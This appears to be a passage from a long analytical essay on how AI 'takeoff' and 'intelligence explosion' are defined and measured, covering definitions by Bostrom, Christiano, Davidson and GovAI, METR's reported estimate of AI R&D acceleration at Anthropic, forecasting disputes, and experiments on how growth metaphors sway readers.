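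The speed of takeoff affects this dispute but doesn't settle it. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are about 9 per cent more capable if capability doubles every four years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A fast worldwide takeoff could therefore become a local one. But if the rival can copy the leader's work within a week, the six-month lead won't last, however fast capability doubles.

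Yudkowsky has since changed part of his view. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks humans may make large enough leaps by improving AI in ordinary ways before recursive self-improvement begins.

### World output and automated tasks

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects both an intelligence explosion and a slow takeoff, which he argued is more likely than a fast one in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He replaced Bostrom's categories with an economic test. As reproduced in the discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, the test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some "complete" period of four years before it first doubles within a single year. He added a parallel condition with periods of eight years and two years. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* states the test more briefly, without the word "complete".

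A takeoff counts as slow only if a four-year doubling of output finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, a sudden doubling would pass as slow, because output that doubles during 2040 has also at least doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040, unless it fell in the first three. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above today's rate but below the 30 per cent that many economists call explosive.

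History gives some evidence of whether growth usually speeds up in this orderly way. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for doublings that had no earlier doubling over a period four times as long. In one near miss, there was no slower doubling in the 1,200 years immediately before, but there was one in an earlier 1,200-year period that ended in 1200 AD. World output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so he suggested that this might be a different kind of case. If the test only counts doublings, a recovery from a slump can look like an unprecedented acceleration.

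World output can also fail to reflect large changes in AI. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and the other half stay the same price. The basket now costs 55 per cent as much, so the same resources buy 1.8 times as much. Even if the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, output by this measure would not quite double. Real statistics adjust the basket as people change what they buy, but they also give less weight to whatever has become cheap. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects GDP for both purposes named in its title.

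A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* argued that reasons to doubt AI will soon transform the economy count against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against one in which AI improves gradually and the economy hardly responds. These doubts are therefore no reason to expect a sudden jump.

Tom Davidson's measure avoids this because it is based on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. It runs from when AI can perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it can perform all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that refers to jobs instead of tasks, gives his prediction as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. If AI makes a task almost free, that task's share of the economy shrinks, so the economic weights have to come from a fixed year.

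More recent forecasts often measure takeoff by progress within AI research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best engineers at an AI company faster and more cheaply. It ends at artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress within months. This definition has no fixed start or finish and depends only on how much faster progress becomes. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues set in 2026 is that growth would keep accelerating without additional people or computers, and it specifies no duration.

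| Definition | Start | End | Quantity | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rostow | Investment at 5% of income or less | Investment above 10% | Investment share, plus two other conditions | Two or three decades |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Machine intelligence | Fast in days, slow in decades |
| Christiano | No fixed level of AI | First one-year doubling | World output | Slow if a complete four-year doubling comes first |
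| Tom Davidson | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% | Tasks, weighted by value | Predicted to take about three years |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | Skill at AI research, then at all cognitive work | About a year in the scenario |

Altman's announcement that the takeoff had started can be judged true or false once takeoff is defined, but the answer depends on the definition. For it to be true, AI would have to have reached human level by June 2025 under Bostrom's definition, or been able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks by then under Davidson's. If Altman meant that a four-year doubling of world output had begun, growth would have to rise from about 3 per cent a year to an average of 19 per cent over those four years, and anyone could check by the middle of 2029.

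### A takeoff that is both fast and slow

These definitions can conflict when applied to the same events. In the invented example below, world output starts at 100 and grows by 19 per cent a year for four years. AI reaches human level on 1 January 2034 and superintelligence on 4 January. Because new factories and power stations take time to build, output grows by 50 per cent in 2034 and does not double within a single year until 2035.

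| Start of year | World output | Cognitive tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 20% |
| 2031 | 119 | 35% |
| 2032 | 142 | 50% |
| 2033 | 169 | 70% |
| 2034 | 201 | 100% |
| 2035 | 301 | 100% |
| 2036 | 602 | 100% |

Bostrom would call this a fast takeoff because it took three days. Christiano would call it slow, since output doubled between 2030 and 2034, before the one-year doubling began. By Davidson's measure it took four years, a little longer than he predicted.

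The two definitions can also conflict in the opposite direction. If AI reached human level in 2030 and superintelligence only in 2060, but laws kept it out of most industries until 2045, output could grow by 3 per cent a year until the laws lapsed and then double in twelve months. This takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's, even though the doubling came from a change in the law while AI itself was improving gradually.

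### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean something much more abrupt than the phrase suggests to many readers, who imagine robots living alongside people for generations while governments gradually adapt. He expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one.

A slow takeoff can have a larger effect early on than a fast one. In two hypothetical worlds, output first doubles within a year in 2040. In the slow world, output also doubled over the four years before 2040. In the fast world, it grew by 3 per cent a year over those four years, or 13 per cent in all. By the end of 2039, people in the slow world have lived through the fastest growth in history, while people in the fast world may have noticed nothing unusual.

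The comparison assumes that both worlds reach the one-year doubling at the same time. People who expect a slow takeoff often also expect very powerful AI to arrive later, in which case its large effects may come later too. "Slow means sooner" is therefore true relative to the arrival of powerful AI but may be false relative to today.

The label also leads people to believe that a slow takeoff would be safe. A slow takeoff would give governments warnings and researchers weaker systems to experiment on, but the warnings might come only a few years before the danger. Several powerful systems might also exist at once, so a safe one would have to compete with unsafe ones, whereas in a sudden takeoff the first system might face no rivals except people. A plan that works for one kind of takeoff may therefore fail for the other.

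### Speed and suddenness

AISafety.info defines a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superintelligence that happens "quickly and suddenly instead of gradually", and a soft takeoff as the opposite. This definition combines speed with suddenness, but a change can be quick without being sudden. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down it.

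Suppose a measure of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. One night it jumps by 50 points, then goes back to rising by 10 a year. That takeoff is sudden, but the next 50 points take five years. In another case, capability doubles every month without any jump, and after a year it is 4,096 times higher. Someone who measured it once a year would see a jump there too. A claim about discontinuity therefore needs a standard of comparison, such as how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once, which is five in the first case.

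The main argument against a jump is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Christiano infers that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans seems to count against this, since a modest difference in brains separates an animal that uses sticks from one that builds rockets. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. This reply is weaker for differences among humans. John von Neumann had exceptional ability with a brain about the same size as other people's, and evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees.

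Better algorithms could also produce a jump. A problem that no computer could solve in a century may take seconds once someone finds the right method. If the last obstacle to powerful AI were a problem of this kind, a slightly worse algorithm might be useless. Supporters could strengthen this argument by finding past cases in which such a discovery quickly had a large effect on the economy.

### What the aircraft adds

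An aircraft's speed and height rise continuously during takeoff, but its wheels still leave the ground at a particular moment. "Takeoff" therefore allows for a threshold without a jump, which "explosion" makes harder to picture. Kuznets compared Rostow's preconditions to checking and fuelling the plane, and self-sustained growth to the flight afterwards. The second comparison is poor, because an aircraft stays up only while it has fuel to burn or height to lose. Rostow's critics pointed out that a country might begin to take off and fail.

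The AI definitions of takeoff have no equivalent of a runway. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, tells pilots to check that the surface is firm and long enough and that nothing obstructs the path. An aircraft that gathers speed too slowly runs out of room. An AI takeoff in Davidson's sense that took thirty years would still be a takeoff, only a slow one, because his definition sets no time limit. A forecaster who believes there is a limit, for example that investors will stop paying for larger computers after a certain date, has to state it separately.

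Aviation also has a precise point of no return, a speed called V1. Above V1, the crew should no longer abandon the takeoff, because they might not be able to stop before the runway ends. Airbus explains that V1 must be higher than the speed at which an engine failure would still allow a safe departure, since people are assumed to need a second to react. Crews know V1 before they start to roll. None of the AI definitions includes a comparable point. Bostrom's crossover doesn't qualify, because a system that does most of the work on its own improvement could still have an off switch.

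The idea of V1, the speed past which braking is more dangerous than continuing the takeoff, could mislead readers more seriously than the idea of a runway. A reader who hears that AI takeoff has begun may conclude that it is too late to stop safely. For an aircraft, that conclusion depends on the length of the runway and the power of the brakes. For AI, it would need its own evidence, such as a reason to think that a company would do more harm by halting its most capable systems than by keeping them running.

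An aircraft taking off also has a pilot, who chose to leave the ground and has a destination. Rostow's third condition is slightly similar, since it requires institutions that keep growth going, and governments in poor countries did try to plan their take-offs. In Yudkowsky's local takeoff, one company might at least control the process when it started. In Hanson's, thousands of firms would each make their own decisions, and nobody could control the process as a whole.

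## Which quantity is said to explode, and what the measurements show

Most definitions of takeoff name a quantity, but the quantity in Bostrom's definition, machine intelligence, has no agreed unit. World output is measured in dollars and Rostow's investment share in per cent, so anyone with the figures can calculate their growth rates. A forecaster who says intelligence will grow exponentially still has to specify how it is measured.

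### Rankings and scales

Suppose a developer releases five AI systems, one a year, and experts agree only that each is more intelligent than the one before. If the systems are labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, intelligence appears to rise in a straight line. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 it appears to double every year, and with 1, 50, 70, 80 and 85 it appears to level off. All three sets preserve the ranking, and the experts have no basis for choosing among them. "Intelligence grew exponentially" has no fixed meaning on a scale that gives only a ranking, because changing the labels can make it true or false without any change in the systems.

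Better measurement doesn't remove the problem. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games, but Ord points out that a player's rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves, ignoring draws.

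| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, but the share of games it wins has nearly stopped rising. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. Ord notes that some papers contrast this with faster progress in other fields, although they could equally have called it exponential. Measures of general AI capability have the same ambiguity, and he finds very little discussion of which scale is most natural.

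A finite-time singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. But other changes of measure can remove one. Suppose an AI system fails once in 10 tasks, later once in 100, and finally never. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to infinity, while the same improvement takes the share of tasks it does correctly from 90 per cent to 99 to 100.

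### Intelligence, speed, efficiency and labour

People who speak of an intelligence explosion often mean a quantity that is easier to measure than intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level, from a speed explosion, in which computing resources rise rapidly. The paper responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) considers both and a combination of them.

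Chalmers avoided having to define intelligence. As Hutter summarizes the argument, many cognitive capacities are correlated with intelligence, and these capacities might explode, so intelligence might explode too. The weak point is the correlation, which Chalmers listed among the possible obstacles. A machine can have one capacity without the others that usually accompany it in people. Chess programs, for instance, became better than any human player but could not write a letter.

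A thought experiment about simulated people living in a simulated world illustrates how speed and intelligence differ. If the computers run everything twice as fast, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks and surroundings speed up along with their thoughts. People outside notice at first, but after enough doublings they can no longer follow what is happening. Hutter thinks the society might then look like random noise to them. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has occurred if neither group experiences one.

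The answer depends on the measure. The society solves more problems per year than before, but it may not be able to solve any problem that it couldn't have solved earlier with more time. Problems solved per year could be the quantity that matters to a government worried about being overtaken, but it isn't the one that matters to a scientist who wants to know whether machines will have ideas that no human could have.

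Hutter also distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which an increasing amount of matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. In an outward explosion, people outside soon have to compete with the machines for resources. Someone who watched only electricity use and construction sites would see an outward explosion coming but could miss an inward one.

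Many recent economic models describe growth in efficiency, which Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". In these models, the amount of AI labour equals the number of computers multiplied by how efficiently they run AI. Suppose a company's computers can run 1,000 copies of an AI engineer, and the software's efficiency doubles ten times. The same computers can then run 1,024,000 copies, which gives the company 1,024 times as much AI labour, although each copy is only as intelligent as the original.

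Ord regards such models as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do both. Still, more labour alone could matter a great deal. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. GovAI estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

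But no amount of efficiency guarantees general intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. Ord suspects performance may level off on problems without such a check. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom he cites, argues that intelligence is the ability to acquire capabilities efficiently, rather than a collection of capabilities. By that standard, a system that learned the same skills from a tenth of the data would be more intelligent, even with identical test scores.

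### Two definitions that can be scored

One way to avoid choosing a unit of intelligence is to compare progress with earlier progress. The GovAI paper does this in its definition, which requires years of progress within months and requires that AI drive the acceleration. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the GovAI paper came out on 28 September and that its authors wrote in a personal capacity.

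The research group AI Impacts used a different definition in its survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked AI researchers to assess the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The table applies the six questions for testing a metaphor to both definitions.

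| Question | GovAI | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity changes? | Progress in AI | Technological progress, including AI |
| Which relations carry over from an explosion? | Speed and self-feeding | Speed and self-feeding |
| What number marks success? | Years of progress in months or less | More than ten times faster |
| By when? | No date | Within five years, once AI does nearly all research |
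| Which rival account predicts otherwise? | Progress stays rapid but largely steady | Any speed-up stays below tenfold |
| What would count against it? | AI takes over AI research without a large speed-up | Five years pass without a tenfold speed-up |

The survey's definition has a clearer number than GovAI's "years into months." That phrase could mean two years of progress in eleven months, which is only a little over twice as fast, or ten years in one month, which is 120 times as fast. GovAI evidently means a large speed-up, since it calls the change a qualitative shift. A forecaster could make GovAI's definition scorable by predicting, for example, a sixfold speed-up, in which some six-month period before the end of 2029 brings as much progress as three years did at the earlier rate.

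The deadlines are also a problem. The survey's five years start only when AI does nearly all research and development, so the claim can't be proved wrong before then. The claim also covers technology in general, including fields such as medicine, where trials take years. AI research could become ten times faster while progress in those fields barely changed.

Comparing progress with earlier progress doesn't avoid the scale problem entirely, because someone has to estimate how long the latest advance would have taken at the old pace. Suppose an index of AI capability stands at 100, 110, 120 and 140 in successive years. At the old pace of 10 points a year, the last year's advance would have taken two years. If the makers of the index had given the last system 130 instead, the systems would rank in the same order, but the index would show no acceleration.

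Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, limits this freedom. It uses a statistical model related to the one behind Elo ratings, in which a system's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. The spacing between scores therefore reflects test results and isn't just a choice of labels, though it still depends on the statistical model and on which tests Epoch includes.

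### Measurements of speed

The claim that an intelligence explosion has begun is about the present, so measurements should be able to test it. Some of the most relevant measurements come from inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

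At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress take a little under 13 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At three times the pace, two years of progress would take eight months, which is literally "years into months" but well short of the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts definition.

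The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals.

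Unreleased models also affected the estimates. Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration by September. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces successive estimates from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in that for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9, which includes newer internal models. He grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Epoch AI's public data fit that argument. The best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to 1 September 2026, with no clear speed-up.

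These results are compatible, since a company can improve its internal models faster than the public frontier moves. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold the evidence, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

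METR listed other limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low for future periods if Anthropic automates more of its research.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company. In a hypothetical case where AI made half of the work behind a new model 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 54 per cent as long, so the company would move about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures could be roughly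 right in this way.

#### Time horizons

METR is better known for measuring a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a rate that would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year. By May, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR's test tasks don't go beyond that length, so it calls longer measurements unreliable, and a 30-hour horizon could be indistinguishable from a 300-hour one.

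Longer tasks would fix that limit, but Ord sees a deeper one that they would not fix. A time horizon resembles the number of tasks per failure, so it could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kind of routine computer work that METR tests. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, so an infinite time horizon would not mean infinite intelligence or prove that an intelligence explosion had occurred.

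Forecasters have had trouble with time horizons for a related reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had been extrapolating time horizons, but they didn't know which horizon corresponded to that point, or whether any finite one did. In August they added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers to their forecasts.

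Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of the METR trend are wrong about real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of OpenAI's own research tasks that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR extrapolations or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He attributes the difference to a selection effect, because tests need tasks that a computer can score as passed or failed, and real work is messier.

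Naam's argument is good evidence that a model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any two-day job. It is weaker evidence against METR's findings at Anthropic, because he uses little or no data from that company, which had not published comparable figures. Naam and METR also measure different things. A company's models can improve twice as fast on an index of well-defined tasks while the length of the messy tasks they can complete grows slowly.

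OpenAI has proposed another quantity for monitoring the pace of AI. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, in November it published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is a precise measure, but researchers also use its logarithm, and a steady percentage improvement in perplexity is a straight line on that scale. Perplexity cannot explode, because it improves by falling and can never fall below 1, and real text is too unpredictable for a model to reach even 1.

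### Measurements of self-amplification

A faster pace would satisfy only part of GovAI's definition, which also requires the acceleration to come from AI. A company that doubled its pace by hiring twice as many researchers would not have started an intelligence explosion. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

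If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 90 per cent speed-up, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrive at the same figure and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But this doesn't establish that the process amplifies itself, because AI could have sped up research once without making it keep accelerating. To show self-amplification, researchers would have to measure how much each further improvement in AI speeds up later ones, and compare that with how much harder research becomes.

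In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point of capability, below the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If these gains compound, ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent and 4 times at 15. In their models, the growing difficulty of research more than offsets the 2.4-fold increase, even though an increase of that size sounds like an explosion. GovAI cites this work in saying that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

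If the sentence "an intelligence explosion has begun" means that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers, it was false in July, assuming Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate was right. METR's report found a faster pace and attributed most of it to AI, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence had become true by October, because the 1.9 doesn't measure how strongly one improvement drives the next. If the sentence means only that AI systems help to build better AI systems, it was already true.

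The most striking figures on automation don't measure the loop either. GovAI reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe how much work AI does, and a company could automate many tasks that had never slowed its progress. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly advanced research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

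Other companies have begun to describe such a loop. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Brin's metaphor suggests repetition rather than an explosion, though he can hardly have meant that the company would make no progress. Neither the metaphor nor the rating specifies how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

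In Burtsev's model, a widening lead between companies would be indirect evidence of self-amplification. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch index, so no such lead was visible between the two companies. That is only weak evidence against amplification, because both companies may have better unreleased models, and rivals can copy one another's methods.

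#### What would happen after full automation

GovAI's case for an explosion depends less on the current speed of progress than on what would happen if AI did all AI research. It uses the same *r* as Eth and Davidson, and *r* must be above 1 for progress to speed up. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. GovAI calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

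That would reach the tenfold figure in the AI Impacts definition, though only for AI. The conditions are demanding, because researchers may run short of computing power, training time and data. GovAI expects the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

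### Disagreement about what comes next

METR's report changed several forecasts. Before it, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasters, gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After it, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

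Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that happening in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. He also warns that forecasters often have different milestones in mind when they give dates. An AI that can take over AI research may come well before one that can do every job on a computer, so two people who both say "2027" may be predicting different things.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field et al., 2026) explored such disagreements through interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants broadly agreed that AI systems would develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth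 than company researchers, possibly because company researchers see evidence that others don't, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to work where they think it will happen. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

A workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that more data may not settle the disagreement. According to its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), participants made different assumptions about how AI research works and could fit the same new results to those assumptions. For example, someone who thinks human judgement will remain the bottleneck could see METR's twofold speed-up as close to the maximum, while someone who expects AI to replace that judgement could see it as an early stage.

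The sceptic and the believer could still make different predictions. For instance, they might agree on a method now and each forecast how fast Anthropic's scores will be growing in October 2027 compared with the period before October 2025. If the sceptic expects less than three times the earlier rate and the believer expects more than six times, the result could count clearly against one of them, though it would not prove that growth will continue.

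Better data on how the companies divide their research spending would also help economists estimate the returns to research more accurately and judge whether computing power limits progress. GovAI wants governments to consider requiring companies to report how much they spend on human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research.

A company could test the strength of the loop more directly by giving two matched teams the same research problem and computing budget, but letting one team use this year's AI models and the other only last year's. The difference in their results would indicate how much a year's improvement in AI helps research. If the company repeated the test with new problems and kept one team on the older models, any decline in that team's results would indicate how quickly research was getting harder.

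## How growth metaphors affect readers and shape arguments

People can read the same measurements of AI progress and disagree about what will happen next. Some of that disagreement may come from the words used to describe the measurements. Researchers can test this by giving readers identical figures with different metaphors, as psychologists have done with share prices and crime rates.

### Share prices that climb

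Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, distinguished two kinds of metaphor in stock market commentary. An agent metaphor describes a price as acting, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher". An object metaphor describes it as a thing moved by outside forces, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". People tend to explain an action by something lasting in whoever performs it, such as a goal, so the researchers predicted that readers of "climbed" would expect the rise to continue.

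In their first study, Cornell undergraduates saw how the Nasdaq index had moved on six days, three rising and three falling. Each day came with a short comment that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. Some students saw the prices as a chart and others as a table of numbers. For each day, all the students rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The figures below are the average gap between ratings after rising days and after falling days, so a larger figure means students more strongly expected the trend to continue.

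| Comment | Prices in a chart | Prices in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors such as "climbed" strengthened the students' expectation that the trend would continue. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in their forecasts that other factors did not explain. The effect on their guesses about what the commentator expected was about three times as large. When the researchers controlled for those guesses, the effect on the students' own forecasts disappeared. The students may have taken "climbed" as a sign that an expert believed the trend would continue.

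Morris and colleagues reject that explanation because a sign of confidence should work just as well beside a table, and the metaphors made a clear difference only beside a chart. But this is weak evidence, because for the students' own forecasts, the difference in the metaphors' effect between charts and tables was not statistically significant. The paper also reports 64 participants, while its statistical tests imply about 108.

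Daily share price movements are close to random, so the students had no good reason to expect a day's trend to continue. Epoch's index of AI capabilities, by contrast, has risen for years, and anyone who expected it to keep rising has so far been right. A metaphor that makes readers expect more of the same could therefore make their forecasts of AI more or less accurate, depending on whether the trend continues.

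It isn't obvious which kind of metaphor "explosion" is, because a blast has no goal but its energy comes from inside. It should affect readers the way "climbed" does if they respond to the idea of an inner cause, but not if they need to imagine a person or an animal.

Price trends also influence commentators' choice of metaphor. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of three market indices from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. About 39 per cent used agent metaphors, 30 per cent used object metaphors and 31 per cent used neither. The more an index had risen that day, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). The pattern also appeared in a falling market and in a laboratory experiment where participants wrote the commentary.

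A journalist who looks at a rising chart of AI scores may write that AI "races ahead" only because the line goes up. In that case, the verb describes only the rise in scores, and readers can't infer from it what is driving the progress.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and opinion are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one that called it a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group emphasized policing and punishment, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The rest mostly wanted social reform, such as better schools.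 Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics.

A version in which the reports differed by only one word gave a similar result among 253 adults online, with 71 per cent for the beast and 54 per cent for the virus. But the word had this effect only when it was part of the description. When people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

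The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. In another experiment, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. When it was in the last sentence, it had no detectable effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor influences how people interpret what they read after it. If the same is true of writing about AI, the word "explosion" influences readers more in a headline than in a closing paragraph.

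*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, their 2013 follow-up, reported an effect even on readers who could not remember which metaphor they had seen. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the work in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* with several additions, including a version of the report that called crime only "a problem". Another version left out the report's other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", because they might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds.

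None of their four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, 53 per cent of the beast group, 55 per cent of the virus group and 56 per cent of the "problem" group chose an enforcement measure first from a list of five measures. In the two experiments that also recorded opinions before participants read the report, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used. An article about very fast AI progress might also alarm its readers because of its subject, whether or not it mentions an explosion.

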